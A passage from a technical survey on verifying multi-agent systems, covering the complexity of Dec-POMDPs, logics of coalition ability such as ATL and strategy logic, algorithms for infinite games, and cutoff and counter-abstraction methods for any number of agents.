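One question is whether a given joint policy keeps the probability of failure below p. Suppose each agent's policy is a controller with a few memory states, which chooses an action and the next memory state from the current observation and memory state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) point out in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* that the environment's state, the observations and the controllers' memory then form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. A checker can calculate the probability of failure by stepping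 the chain forward. The number of chain states is at most the product of the number of values each part can take. With 1,000 environment states and two agents, each with two observations and ten memory states, the chain has at most 400,000 states. With ten such agents, the maximum is about 10¹⁶. Checking a given design is therefore feasible for a fixed number of agents, but the number of states grows exponentially as agents are added, a problem known as state explosion.

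Sinha and colleagues also search for good controllers, improving one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. Their method reaches a local optimum, where no single agent can improve the result alone, in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the reward is the probability of a failure, any policy that such a search finds is a counterexample, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no counterexample exists.

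An example from the paper shows how improving one agent at a time can miss the best joint outcome. Two agents each have two actions, and their shared reward is 2 if both choose their first action, 6 if both choose their second, and −10 otherwise. If both start by choosing the first action with probability 0.9, improving one agent at a time leads to a reward of 2 and stops there, because if either agent then switched alone, the reward would fall to −10. A verifier that took 2 as the maximum would understate it by a factor of three. The paper's method gives extra weight to high rewards early on, which leads to 6 in this game but does not guarantee the global maximum in others.

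In these questions, all the agents form one team. Logics of coalition ability instead express what some of the agents can achieve regardless of what the others do.

### Unbounded horizons

Without a limit on the number of steps, the question about p becomes undecidable, even for one agent. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 using probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between finitely many states as they read a string. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string makes it accept with probability above p. In the proof, the string describes a computation of an arbitrary machine, and the automaton uses random tests to check that each step follows from the last. Some string passes with high enough probability exactly when the machine halts.

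An agent that observes nothing can supply the string, one symbol per action, and then choose an action that stops the automaton. If stopping in an accepting state counts as the failure, the best policy corresponds to the best string. Adding a second agent with only one action makes this a Dec-POMDP, so the result also applies to groups of agents.

The graph search for positive probability still works without a horizon because there are only finitely many joint states. If rewards are discounted by a fixed factor below 1 at each step, those in the distant future hardly matter, so a long finite horizon gives an approximate answer. But a discounted probability of failure gives late failures less weight than early ones, which may not be appropriate for a safety requirement.

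### Easier classes

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) looked for restrictions that lower the complexity of decentralised decision problems. In their main example, two robots that cannot see each other have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position, and each move has some probability of failing.

This system has independent transitions, because the joint state splits into one part per agent and each agent's actions affect only its own part. It has independent observations, because what one robot sees does not depend on the other. It is also a Dec-MDP, because the two positions together make up the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that under these three conditions each robot needs only its current position and the time, because its earlier positions reveal nothing about the other robot. A local policy is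 then a table of polynomial size, so the joint policy can serve as a short certificate, and the decision problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. It stays NP-hard because the best table for one robot depends on the other's table, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1982 that coordinating such choices is hard even for a very simple team decision.

Restricting the reward alone is much less effective. In a goal-oriented problem, every action carries a penalty and the team gets a reward only if it ends in a goal state. Goldman and Zilberstein show that such Dec-MDPs are still NEXP-complete. Their proof adds a goal state to the tiling construction, which the agents reach only if they pass the checks. If the robots are also independent, there is a single goal and all actions carry the same penalty, each robot can take the quickest route to its own part of the goal, and the problem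 becomes P-complete. Several goals are also manageable if a robot never benefits from switching goals on the way.

| Finite-horizon problem | Complexity | What a policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | State and time |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Observation history |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Each agent's own history |
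| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete | Each agent's own history |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete | Each agent's own state and time |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete | Each agent's own state and time |

Independence is a strong condition because it excludes conflicts over shared resources, which are often the reason for verifying a group. It fails when two robots push the same obstacle from opposite sides, since the result for each depends on what the other does. It also fails for the coding agents that share two files, since whether agent 1 gets lock A depends on whether agent 2 holds it.

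### Communication

Free communication can remove the difficulty. Suppose that after every step each agent sends its observation to all the others, and every message arrives before the next action. All the agents then have the same information, so together they can act as a single agent that observes (o₁, o₂) and chooses (a₁, a₂). If the combined observations reveal the state, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the problem is P-complete. If they don't, it is a single-agent problem with partial observations, which is PSPACE-complete.

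A verifier can use this even when the real agents cannot communicate. A controller that sees everything the agents see can carry out any joint policy that the separate agents can, so its highest failure probability is an upper bound on theirs. If the controller also sees the full state, the bound can be computed in polynomial time from an explicit description. Because this bound is an over-approximation, it can raise false alarms. For the second 2 × 2 grid, the bound is 1, but the true maximum is 15/16.

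Goldman and Zilberstein find that when messages carry a penalty, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because the penalty may be so high that sending nothing is best. They also prove that if the agents' observations together reveal the state and all messages carry the same penalty, no language does better than sending the latest observation. If the penalties differ, a shorter message might be better, as when a robot needs to send only one of its two coordinates.

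Agents can also communicate without a message channel, by using actions that affect what other agents observe as signals. Goldman and Zilberstein show that a Dec-MDP with direct messages can be translated into one without them by adding one bit to the state, which marks when the agents are communicating through their actions. A coding agent could signal by holding lock A or leaving it free, if the others can see whether their requests for the lock succeed. The Dec-POMDP already covers such signals, so a bound over all joint policies accounts for them.

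Any Dec-POMDP can also be rewritten as a single-agent problem without assuming that the agents communicate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact reduction in which the state is a probability distribution over the environment's states and all the agents' histories. Before the agents start, a central planner uses this distribution to choose, for each step, a rule that maps histories to actions. The problem then has the form of an ordinary Markov decision process, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of rules grows even faster.

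### Interchangeable agents

When many agents are alike, the outcome may depend only on how many of them do something, not on which ones. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) divide the agents into groups whose members have the same actions and observations. They require that swapping the actions or observations of two members never changes the transition probabilities, the reward or the observation probabilities. If eight of twelve such agents choose action a and four choose b, there are 495 ways to assign the actions, and all have the same effect. The model can therefore store one count, (8, 4), instead of 495 entries.

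An earlier method counted actions and observations in this way. This made the model smaller but let policies react to each possible count of observations. The number of policies then grew exponentially, because its exponent includes the number of possible counts, which grows with the number of agents. Karabulut and Braun instead leave each agent's policies unchanged and count how many agents follow each one.

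An agent with two actions and two observations has eight local policies over two steps. Twelve such agents can combine them in 8¹² ways, or about 69 billion, but there are only 50,388 different counts of how many agents use each policy. For a hundred agents, counting reduces the number of joint policies from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 26 billion. In general, N agents in K groups have at most Nᴷᵖ joint policies with different counts, where p is the number of local policies. If the numbers of groups, actions, observations and steps are fixed, then the size of the model, the cost of evaluating a joint policy and the running time of the paper's planning algorithm are all polynomial in N.

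The horizon remains a serious obstacle, because p is a^((oᵀ−1)/(o−1)), which grows doubly exponentially with T. With a third step, the eight local policies become 128, and a hundred agents have about 10⁶⁶ different counts. The method also helps little with small groups. In a standard test problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and decide which to open. Over two steps each agent has 27 policies, and counting reduces the 729 pairs of policies only to 378. Karabulut and Braun conclude that the method is worthwhile only when there are many more agents than actions and observations.

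The theorem also takes the number of environment states as given. The coding agents' programs may be identical, but the joint state records which agent holds lock A. If that agent and an idle one swap actions, the next joint state can be different, so the agents are not interchangeable in the required sense. The number of joint states also more than doubles with each new agent, and counting policies does not reduce it.

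## Checking what coalitions of agents can bring about

A Dec-POMDP treats all the agents as one team, but a verifier often needs to know what a few agents could do against the rest, for instance whether two compromised agents could block all the others. These few agents form a coalition that chooses its behaviour, while the other agents and the environment may do anything, including whatever is worst for the coalition.

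### Three logics of ability

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, in 1997 to express such abilities. In the file example, call a joint state deadlocked if one agent holds only A and another holds only B. The ATL formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F deadlock

means that agents 1 and 2 have strategies that lead to a deadlock whatever the others do. A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's next action. If all agents move at every step, the formula is true for groups of every size. Agents 1 and 2 start waiting at the first step. At the second, agent 1 requests A and agent 2 requests B. Other agents may compete for the locks, but each lock goes to somebody and no waiting agent can request both, so two different agents end up with one lock each. A single agent cannot force a deadlock, because the others can stay idle.

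In ATL, every temporal operator needs its own coalition operator directly in front of it. The extension ATL* drops this restriction and allows formulas such as

⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G F open

which means that agent 1 can open a door again and again. The closest ATL formula, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F open, means only that agent 1 can always remain able to open it. An agent with a single-use key satisfies the ATL formula by never using the key, but it cannot satisfy the ATL* formula.

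Strategy logic gives strategies names, so that a formula can use the same one twice. An example for two agents is

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ( y (1, x)(2, y) G ¬deadlock ∧ ⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (1, x)(2, z) F both₁ )

where ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ stands for "there is a strategy x", y for "for every strategy y" and (1, x) for "agent 1 follows x". The formula means that agent 1 has one strategy that avoids deadlock whatever agent 2 does, and that also lets agent 1 edit if agent 2 cooperates. It is false. Agent 1 can avoid deadlock by staying idle for ever, and it can edit by locking A and then B while agent 2 stays idle. But as soon as agent 1 starts waiting, agent 2 could do the same and request the other lock. ATL* can express the two abilities separately but cannot require one strategy to provide both.

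### What an agent cannot see

Suppose agent 2 puts down a coin, heads or tails up, and agent 1 then wins if it names the side that is up. If agent 1 can see the coin, it can win by naming the side it sees, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F match is true.

If agent 2 covers the coin, agent 1 gets the same observation in both joint states, so it lacks the information to say "heads" in one and "tails" in the other. Under imperfect information, the logic therefore allows only *uniform* strategies, which choose the same action in all joint states that the agent cannot tell apart. Agent 1 has two of these, "always heads" and "always tails". Agent 2 can beat each of them, so agent 1 can no longer force a match and the formula is false. Agent 2 cannot force a mismatch either, since agent 1 may guess correctly.

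Imperfect information also breaks the standard algorithm. With perfect information, where every agent sees the whole joint state, a checker can evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p by working backwards from the joint states where p holds. In each round it adds every joint state in which the coalition has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the others do, and it stops when there is nothing new to add. The number of rounds is at most the number of joint states, so the running time is polynomial in the length of the explicit list. With a covered coin, however, the algorithm wrongly concludes that agent 1 can win from the start. It adds the heads state because "heads" wins there and the tails state because "tails" wins there, but agent 1 has no uniform strategy that wins in both.

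There are two ways to define what agent 1 can do once the covered coin lies heads up. Under *objective* semantics, it can win because the uniform strategy "always heads" succeeds from the actual state. Under *subjective* semantics, the same strategy must succeed from every state that some member of the coalition considers possible, so agent 1 cannot win.

### What each logic costs

Complexity also depends on the agents' memory. A memoryless strategy uses only the current observation, whereas a perfect-recall strategy can use all observations so far. The table combines classical results with those of He and colleagues, and uses objective semantics. 2EXP means doubly exponential time, in which the exponent is itself exponential. "Non-elementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

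| Logic | Information | Memory | Explicit description | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Perfect | Makes no difference | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| ATL* | Perfect | Perfect recall | 2EXP-complete | 2EXP-complete |
| Strategy logic | Perfect | Perfect recall | Non-elementary | Non-elementary |
| ATL | Imperfect | Memoryless | P^NP-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | Imperfect | Memoryless | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
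| Strategy logic | Imperfect | Memoryless | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| All three | Imperfect | Perfect recall | Undecidable | Undecidable |

P^NP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it gets the answer to any NP question in one step. P^NEXP is defined the same way, but with NEXP questions. AEXP(poly) contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time with guesses that switch between "there is" and "for every" a polynomial number of times.

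Wiebe van der Hoek, Alessio Lomuscio and Michael Wooldridge proved in 2006 that checking ATL properties with perfect information is EXP-complete on succinct systems. Plain reachability on such systems is only PSPACE-complete. ATL is harder because it involves two opposing sides, and a game between them that uses polynomial memory can determine the result of an exponentially long computation. One player claims that a certain tape cell holds a certain symbol at time t. The player supports this with claims about that cell and its two neighbours at time t − 1, and the opponent picks one of the three to challenge. They repeat this until time 0, where the claim can be checked against the input. If the original claim is false, at least one supporting claim is false at each step, and the opponent can always pick it. The game fits in polynomial memory because the players only need to store a time,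 a position and a few symbols, even though the computation may fill an exponentially long tape.

ATL* is harder to check on explicit systems because the checker has to turn the formula into a deterministic automaton that monitors the run, and the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, checking still takes only polynomial time in the size of an explicit system.

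Imperfect information makes even short ATL formulas hard to check. Suppose an opponent picks one clause of a Boolean formula, such as "p or not q", and agent 1 picks a part of that clause, such as "not q". Agent 1 then sees only the variable q and must give it a value, winning if that value makes the chosen part true. A memoryless agent gives q the same value whichever clause led there, so it can always win exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete. An agent with memory could win even without such an assignment, by remembering which value it needed.

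### A corrected theorem

On a succinct system, even a memoryless strategy can be very large. An agent that observes thirty Boolean variables needs a table with over a billion entries. Such a table can serve as a NEXP certificate that a coalition can achieve something, but not that it can't. ATL formulas can nest and negate abilities, as in "agents 1 and 2 can reach a state from which agent 3 cannot recover", so checking them can require establishing both abilities and inabilities. In October 2026, He and colleagues proved that ATL and ATL* are P^NEXP-complete in this setting. They used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to help with proofs.

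He and colleagues show that the problem belongs to P^NEXP by writing out the joint states and evaluating the formula from the inside out. For each ability in the formula and each joint state, this requires asking whether some uniform strategy works from that state. That can be exponentially many questions, but a P^NEXP algorithm can ask only polynomially many. They get around this limit with a theorem by Enrico Malizia, and a counting argument shows why such a theorem is plausible. With a billion joint states, binary search can find the exact number of yes answers using about thirty questions of the form "is the answer yes for at least m joint states?" The certificate for a later NEXP question can then include working strategies for exactly that many joint states. Because the total is known, this also proves that the answer for all the others is no.

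The hardness proof starts from a formula with a row of free bits and some unknown Boolean functions. An assignment to the bits is valid if there are functions that make the formula true for all inputs. The problem is to decide whether the largest valid assignment, read as a binary number, ends in 1.

Suppose there are two bits and only 00 and 01 are valid. In the game that He and colleagues construct, the coalition claims that the first bit is 0 and proposes 01. A challenger can respond in two ways.

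- It can test the proposal. Agents outside the coalition choose an input, and the coalition members that represent the unknown functions give their outputs. Each of them sees only the arguments of its own function, so its strategy is a table for that function.
- It can dispute the claim that the first bit is 0. The game then moves to a stage where the first bit is fixed at 1, and the ATL formula requires that the coalition cannot win from there.

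The coalition passes both because 01 is valid and no valid assignment starts with 1. With more bits, these disputes can lead to further disputes, and the formula needs a nested negation for each level.

The result corrects a 2015 paper in which Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su claimed that the problem was NEXP-complete. Each half of their proof contains an error. The hardness half used a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X f, where X means "at the next step". Under objective semantics, only the coalition's current actions affect whether this formula is true. The list of those actions is short, so checking the formula takes only polynomial memory and cannot be NEXP-hard unless PSPACE equals NEXP. The membership half described an exponential-time computation that switches between "there is" and "for every" polynomially many times. That puts the problem in AEXP(poly), which contains NEXP and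 may be larger.

Under subjective semantics, checking formulas about a single step is already P^NEXP-complete. The coalition may consider exponentially many joint states possible, and its members need an action for every observation they could make in those states.

He and colleagues suggest that the gap between ATL and ATL* on explicit systems may explain why MCMAS supports only ATL. There is no such gap in the worst case on succinct systems, so they propose investigating whether MCMAS could handle ATL* efficiently.

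### Perfect recall and undecidability

A memoryless strategy is a finite table, so a checker could in principle try them all. A strategy with perfect recall can depend on the entire history, so its table is infinite and the checker cannot try every strategy. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman reported that model checking for ATL becomes undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, and credited the result to Mihalis Yannakakis. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a full proof in 2011.

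A Turing machine can be translated into a game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error for ever, written ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok, exactly when the machine never halts. Different runs of the game represent different cells of the tape, and each run follows its cell through the computation. Agent 1 cannot tell the run for one cell from the run for the next cell, agent 2 cannot tell the run for that next cell from the run for the cell after it, and so on in alternation. An agent has to act the same way in two runs it cannot tell apart, so its action links the two cells. The agents use these links to pass the machine's head along the tape. The game has finitely many joint states but no limit on the number of runs, so the runs can represent a tape of any length.

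Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner had proved a similar result about synthesis in 1990. Their question is whether two agents with separate inputs can be given programs that satisfy a temporal-logic rule in every environment. The environment privately sends each agent a series of "next" signals, and after each signal the agent prints a snapshot of a Turing machine's tape. The rule has four parts:

1. After its first signal, an agent prints the machine's starting snapshot.
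2. If both agents have received the same number of signals, they print the same snapshot.
3. If one agent is exactly one signal ahead, its snapshot follows from the other's by one step of the machine.
4. An agent that keeps receiving signals eventually prints a snapshot in which the machine has halted.

A finite automaton can check the rule, because it only has to track whether the two counts are equal or differ by one. Neither agent can observe the other's count, so the only safe plan is to print the machine's true history. Suitable programs therefore exist exactly when the machine halts. The tiling proof for Dec-POMDPs uses the same method to detect inconsistent agents, but its horizon is finite, so the tables are too.

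The difficulty arises when each agent knows something the other does not. Pnueli and Rosner showed that synthesis is decidable for agents in a pipeline, where each passes its output to the next, although the running time is non-elementary. Limiting each agent's memory to a fixed size also makes the problem decidable, since there are then finitely many programs to try. Checking existing finite-state programs is ordinary model checking, which this difficulty does not affect.

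### What holds in equilibrium

A coalition that is able to cause a failure may not want to. *Rational verification*, a term that Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes the agents' goals into account. Given a system, a temporal-logic goal for each agent and a rule, it checks whether the rule holds in every Nash equilibrium, or in at least one.

With perfect information, an algorithm can look for an equilibrium that breaks the rule as follows.

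1. Choose which agents will achieve their goals. With n agents there are 2ⁿ possibilities.
2. For each remaining agent, find the joint states from which all the others together can keep it from its goal. This is an ATL* question about a coalition of n − 1 agents.
3. Search for a run that breaks the rule, in which exactly the chosen agents achieve their goals. If any remaining agent departs from the run, it must land in a joint state from which the others can stop it.

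Such a run is an equilibrium because the other agents can threaten to punish any agent that deviates from it. Solving the games takes most of the time, and the problem is 2EXP-complete, as is model checking for ATL*.

With imperfect information and perfect recall, rational verification is also undecidable. This follows from a game in which agents 1 and 2 have the goal φ and agent 3 has the goal ¬φ. If φ holds in an equilibrium, agent 3 cannot prevent it by changing its strategy, so agents 1 and 2 can force φ. Conversely, if they can force φ, their strategies form an equilibrium with any strategy of agent 3. A procedure that decides whether φ holds in some equilibrium would therefore also decide whether agents 1 and 2 can force φ, which Dima and Țiplea proved undecidable.

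This kind of guarantee depends on the stated goals being accurate. It also covers only changes by one agent at a time, so two agents that change their behaviour together may still break the rule.

### Faster algorithms for infinite games

ATL* and rational verification both rely on solving two-player games that never end. A temporal-logic goal translates into a deterministic parity automaton. As *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains, combining this automaton with the system gives a *parity game*. Each position has a number, and the coalition wins if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even. If the goal is that every request eventually gets a reply, positions with an open request get a 1 and all others get a 0. The coalition then loses only if some request stays open for ever.

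For decades nobody knew an algorithm for parity games that came close to polynomial time. In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial one, a result that Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) calls surprising. Quasipolynomial running times, such as 2^((log₂ n)²), grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, this formula gives 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ gives 2¹⁰²⁴.

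The 2017 methods did not extend to mean-payoff games, in which each move earns a reward and the players compete over the long-run average. Whether stochastic games, which include chance moves, had a quasipolynomial algorithm also remained open. In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts that resolved both cases. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's selection from these manuscripts, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

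At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, covered many of the same games with a more general method. The value of a position depends on the values of the positions that can follow it, so the correct values are a fixed point, a list that one round of updating leaves unchanged. Repeated updating approaches the fixed point, but it can take exponentially many rounds. Their algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per position. In each round it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the box's width. To choose which face it can safely move, it solves problems with half as many dimensions and combines many weak answers by majority vote. The method also approximates the values of discounted games in which the players move simultaneously, as agents often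 do.

In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, went further for games with few chance positions. For a game of size N with k chance positions, their algorithm takes N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations, which is polynomial for any fixed k. With k = 0, it solves mean-payoff games without chance in polynomial time. It therefore also gives a polynomial algorithm for parity games, because a standard translation turns them into mean-payoff games without chance. In this translation, the coalition gets a reward at even-numbered positions and a penalty at odd-numbered ones. The amounts grow exponentially as the numbers get smaller, so when both sides play well, the smallest number that keeps coming up decides whether the long-run average is positive.

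Several checking problems on explicit systems benefit:

- μ-calculus formulas, which are equivalent to parity games, now take polynomial time.
- So do questions about resources, such as whether a robot can keep its battery from ever running out whatever its opponents do.
- The highest probability with which a coalition can guarantee a failure, when the two sides take turns and chance plays a part, takes quasipolynomial time.

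All these running times depend on the number of positions, and a game built from a succinct system has at least one position for each joint state. ATL on succinct systems is still EXP-complete, and ATL* is still 2EXP-complete because its automata can be very large. The turn-based games assume that both players see everything, so the algorithms do not help with the imperfect-information rows of the table.

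### What a current tool can check

*ATL*AS* describes the first tool for full ATL*, for agents with perfect information and perfect recall. The tool builds a parity game in which the coalition commits to a joint action and the other agents then respond. One test used processes that compete for a shared resource, with the rule that each process can ensure it never waits forever, either by getting access or by giving up. The table compares the tool with a version of MCMAS for a fragment of strategy logic that can express the same rule.

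| Processes | States | MCMAS version (seconds) | ATL*AS (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 49 | 234 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 113 | 4,339 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 | 21.4 |

For six processes, the running time falls from almost 17 hours to 21 seconds. The system has only 257 states, but the formula grows with the number of processes and accounts for much of the running time.

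The tool can also check runs that end after a fixed number of steps. These need simpler automata, and checking them was often several orders of magnitude faster. Formula length is still a limit. On a system with about 1,000 states, the tool handled a chain of up to 18 nested requirements, but at 19 none of the three programs it uses to build automata could finish.

The largest realistic test had one attacker, five servers and two defenders with a shared budget. The tool checked versions with over a million states in under an hour. It also calculated the smallest budget that let the defenders guarantee that a server was not compromised at the end of a ten-step attack. That budget was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule that turned observed warning signs into a level of suspicion.

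Real defenders would not see everything the attacker does. Because verification under imperfect information with perfect recall is undecidable, the model approximates imperfect information by letting a defender take certain actions only when its suspicion is high enough. The defenders' strategies can still depend on the whole joint state, including facts that no defender has observed. The budgets are therefore lower bounds for defenders who have to rely on their own observations.

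## Verifying systems with any number of agents

The results so far all fix the number of agents. A proof for fifty coding agents does not cover fifty-one, and in many systems the number changes while the system runs. *Parameterised verification* means proving a property for every number of agents at once. The input is a program for one agent (or one for each of a few roles), an environment and a rule. The task is to decide whether the system obeys the rule for every number n of agents.

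This definition also covers agents that join and leave if each has an extra local state, "absent", in which it does nothing. A system of n agents then includes every pattern of arrivals and departures with at most n present at once. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, reports that translating such open systems into the parameterised setting has produced procedures for verifying them.

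### Why no algorithm settles every case

Checking a system with one agent, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find any violation, because each system has finitely many joint states. If there is no violation, the search never ends. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that parameterised verification is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always determine whether a property holds for every number of agents.

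A larger group of agents can simulate a Turing machine for longer. Each agent stores one cell of the machine's tape, as in the proof that reachability is PSPACE-hard, and the same program works for any number of agents. A group of n agents simulates the machine until it needs more than n cells, and then stops. If the machine halts, it uses finitely many cells, so some large enough group reaches the halting state, but if it runs for ever, no group does. The rule "no agent ever enters the halting state" therefore holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts.

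Verification can be undecidable even for very simple agents. *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings* (Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer, 2019) considers rings of identical, deterministic agents. Each agent sees only its own state and that of the agent before it, and after acting it cannot act again until that neighbour changes. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the agents in a ring of some size could keep acting forever without settling into their intended states. The paper's tool avoids exploring joint states by looking for patterns of actions that can travel round a ring and repeat. It finds such endless runs in rings of several hundred agents in a fraction of a second, but no tool of this kind can confirm their absence for every program.

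### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking a property in systems up to that size settles it for all larger systems. In the file example, two is a cutoff for whether a deadlock can occur. One agent cannot deadlock, but two can, and so can any larger group, because the other agents can stay idle while two deadlock.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio identified a class of systems in which one can read the cutoff off the rule. The agents are identical, any agent may pause, and every other action involves either one agent alone or all of them together. The rule must apply to every run and to every choice of k different agents, and it must not use the operator "at the next step", which could count the agents. Under these conditions k is a cutoff. The proof turns runs of k agents into runs of n agents and back:

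- Given a run of n agents, delete all but the k that the rule mentions. The solo actions of the deleted agents become pauses, and the remaining agents can still perform every shared action.
- Given a run of k agents, let each extra agent copy agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, the extra agents do the same straight afterwards. They are then in the same local state as agent 1, so they can join any shared action that it joins.

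The rule mentions only k agents and does not depend on pauses, so it holds for n agents exactly when it holds for k. This argument fails for the two files, because an extra agent cannot copy agent 1 when agent 1 takes lock A.

The cutoff method does apply to the robot system on which MCMAS ran out of time with ninety robots. Each robot's sensor may be wrong by one position, and the robot halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. Its goal region is positions 2 to 4. The robots advance in step, so no robot moves twice before every other running robot has moved once. The rule that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in its goal region concerns two robots at a time, so two is a cutoff. The system with two robots has 201 joint states, and the tool verified it in under 0.1 seconds, which proves the rule for ninety robots and for every other number. The two-robot system also shows that a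 halted robot does not always know that the others have halted, because their sensor readings may differ.

Agents may also interact one at a time with a shared environment, as the coding agents do with the lock manager. Kouvaros reports that an algorithm can still find a cutoff if the environment never blocks such an interaction when there is only one agent. The lock manager meets this condition because any lock a single agent requests is free. The algorithm takes exponential time. A faster one, linear in the size of the agent's program, also requires that each interaction be possible in only one state of the environment. The lock manager fails this second condition because it can grant A whether or not B is free.

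Some systems have no cutoff. According to Kouvaros, these often contain cycles that the agents can repeat only a certain number of times, depending on the exact size of the group. Kouvaros considers such behaviour impractical and cites strong empirical evidence that real systems have cutoffs.

### Passing a token

In many protocols, a single token circulates and only its holder may use a shared resource. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, found cutoffs for several arrangements of the agents. They assume that the token carries no message, agents cannot choose where it goes or where it comes from, and it keeps returning to every agent. For rules that must hold for every choice of k agents, again without "at the next step", the cutoff is 2k on a ring and k + 1 if every agent can pass the token to every other or if all passes go through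 a central agent.

In the ring result, the k agents in the rule divide the ring into k gaps. Because the rule cannot count steps, all that matters about a gap is whether it contains any agents. One can therefore shrink each occupied gap to a single agent, which leaves at most 2k agents.

An earlier paper by Ayrat Khalimov, Swen Jacobs and Roderick Bloem had stated the cutoff 2k for a wider class of rules, which may mix "for every agent" (∀) with "there is an agent" (∃). Aminof and colleagues, who include Khalimov and Jacobs, showed that this was an error. Their counterexample is

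∃i ∃j ∀k (k is next to i or next to j)

where "next to" means that the token passes directly between the two agents, and each agent counts as next to itself. The formula involves three agents, so the stated cutoff is six. In a ring of six, one can choose i and j opposite each other, and together with their neighbours they make up the whole ring. In a ring of seven, one agent is always left over. A checker that stopped at six would have wrongly declared the formula true for larger rings. Shrinking the gaps works for one choice of three agents at a time, but here i and j stay fixed while k ranges over the entire ring, which reveals how long the gaps are. Such formulas do have a cutoff on rings, just not always 2k.

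If agents can choose the direction in which they send and receive the token, the problem becomes undecidable again. One agent can act as a controller while each of the others stores a bit, and the number of 1s serves as a counter that goes up to n − 1. To add one, the controller sends the token around the ring, and the first agent with a 0 changes it to a 1 and sends the token back. To test for zero, the controller sends the token around the ring, and any agent with a 1 sends it back, so if the token returns from the other side, every bit is 0. With two bits per agent the ring has two counters, and a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. The problem is also undecidable if the token can carry a single bit, even on a ring where it travels only one way.

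### Counting agents

When agents are identical, a checker can record only how many are in each local state. This is the idea behind *counter abstraction*. A hundred agents with five local states each have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint states, but only 4,598,126 possible sets of counts. For a fixed number of local states, the number of possible sets of counts grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

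The locks reduce the count further. With n agents, there are n + 1 configurations in which nobody holds a lock, 3n in which a single agent holds A, B or both, and n − 1 in which one agent holds A and another holds B. The total is 5n, so for a hundred agents, 500 configurations replace 3.3 × 10³³ reachable joint states. Counting requires only that two agents can swap their actions and local states together. It therefore works for the coding agents, even though they fail Karabulut and Braun's test for interchangeable agents, in which two agents swap actions but keep their local states.

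The checker can cover every number of agents at once by recording each count as "none", "one" or "many", where "many" means two or more. The numbers of idle and waiting agents then have three possible values each, and the locks can be held in five ways, so at most 45 abstract configurations are reachable from the start. Two agents never edit at the same time in any of them, which proves that the rule against simultaneous editing holds for groups of every size.

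The abstraction loses some precision. When one of "many" agents leaves a state, either one or many may remain, and the abstract model has to allow both. It is therefore an over-approximation and includes runs that no finite group of agents could produce, such as one in which idle agents start waiting one after another forever. Such runs cause false alarms about liveness properties.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, applied counter abstraction to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by making a robot turn round when it has too few neighbours in range. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended the method to robots that make random choices and used it on foraging robots, among other examples. The highest probability of failure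 in the abstract model is an upper bound on the probability of failure in a swarm of any size. The problem is undecidable for these systems too, so the procedure sometimes gives no answer. Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for probabilistic systems.

### What counting loses

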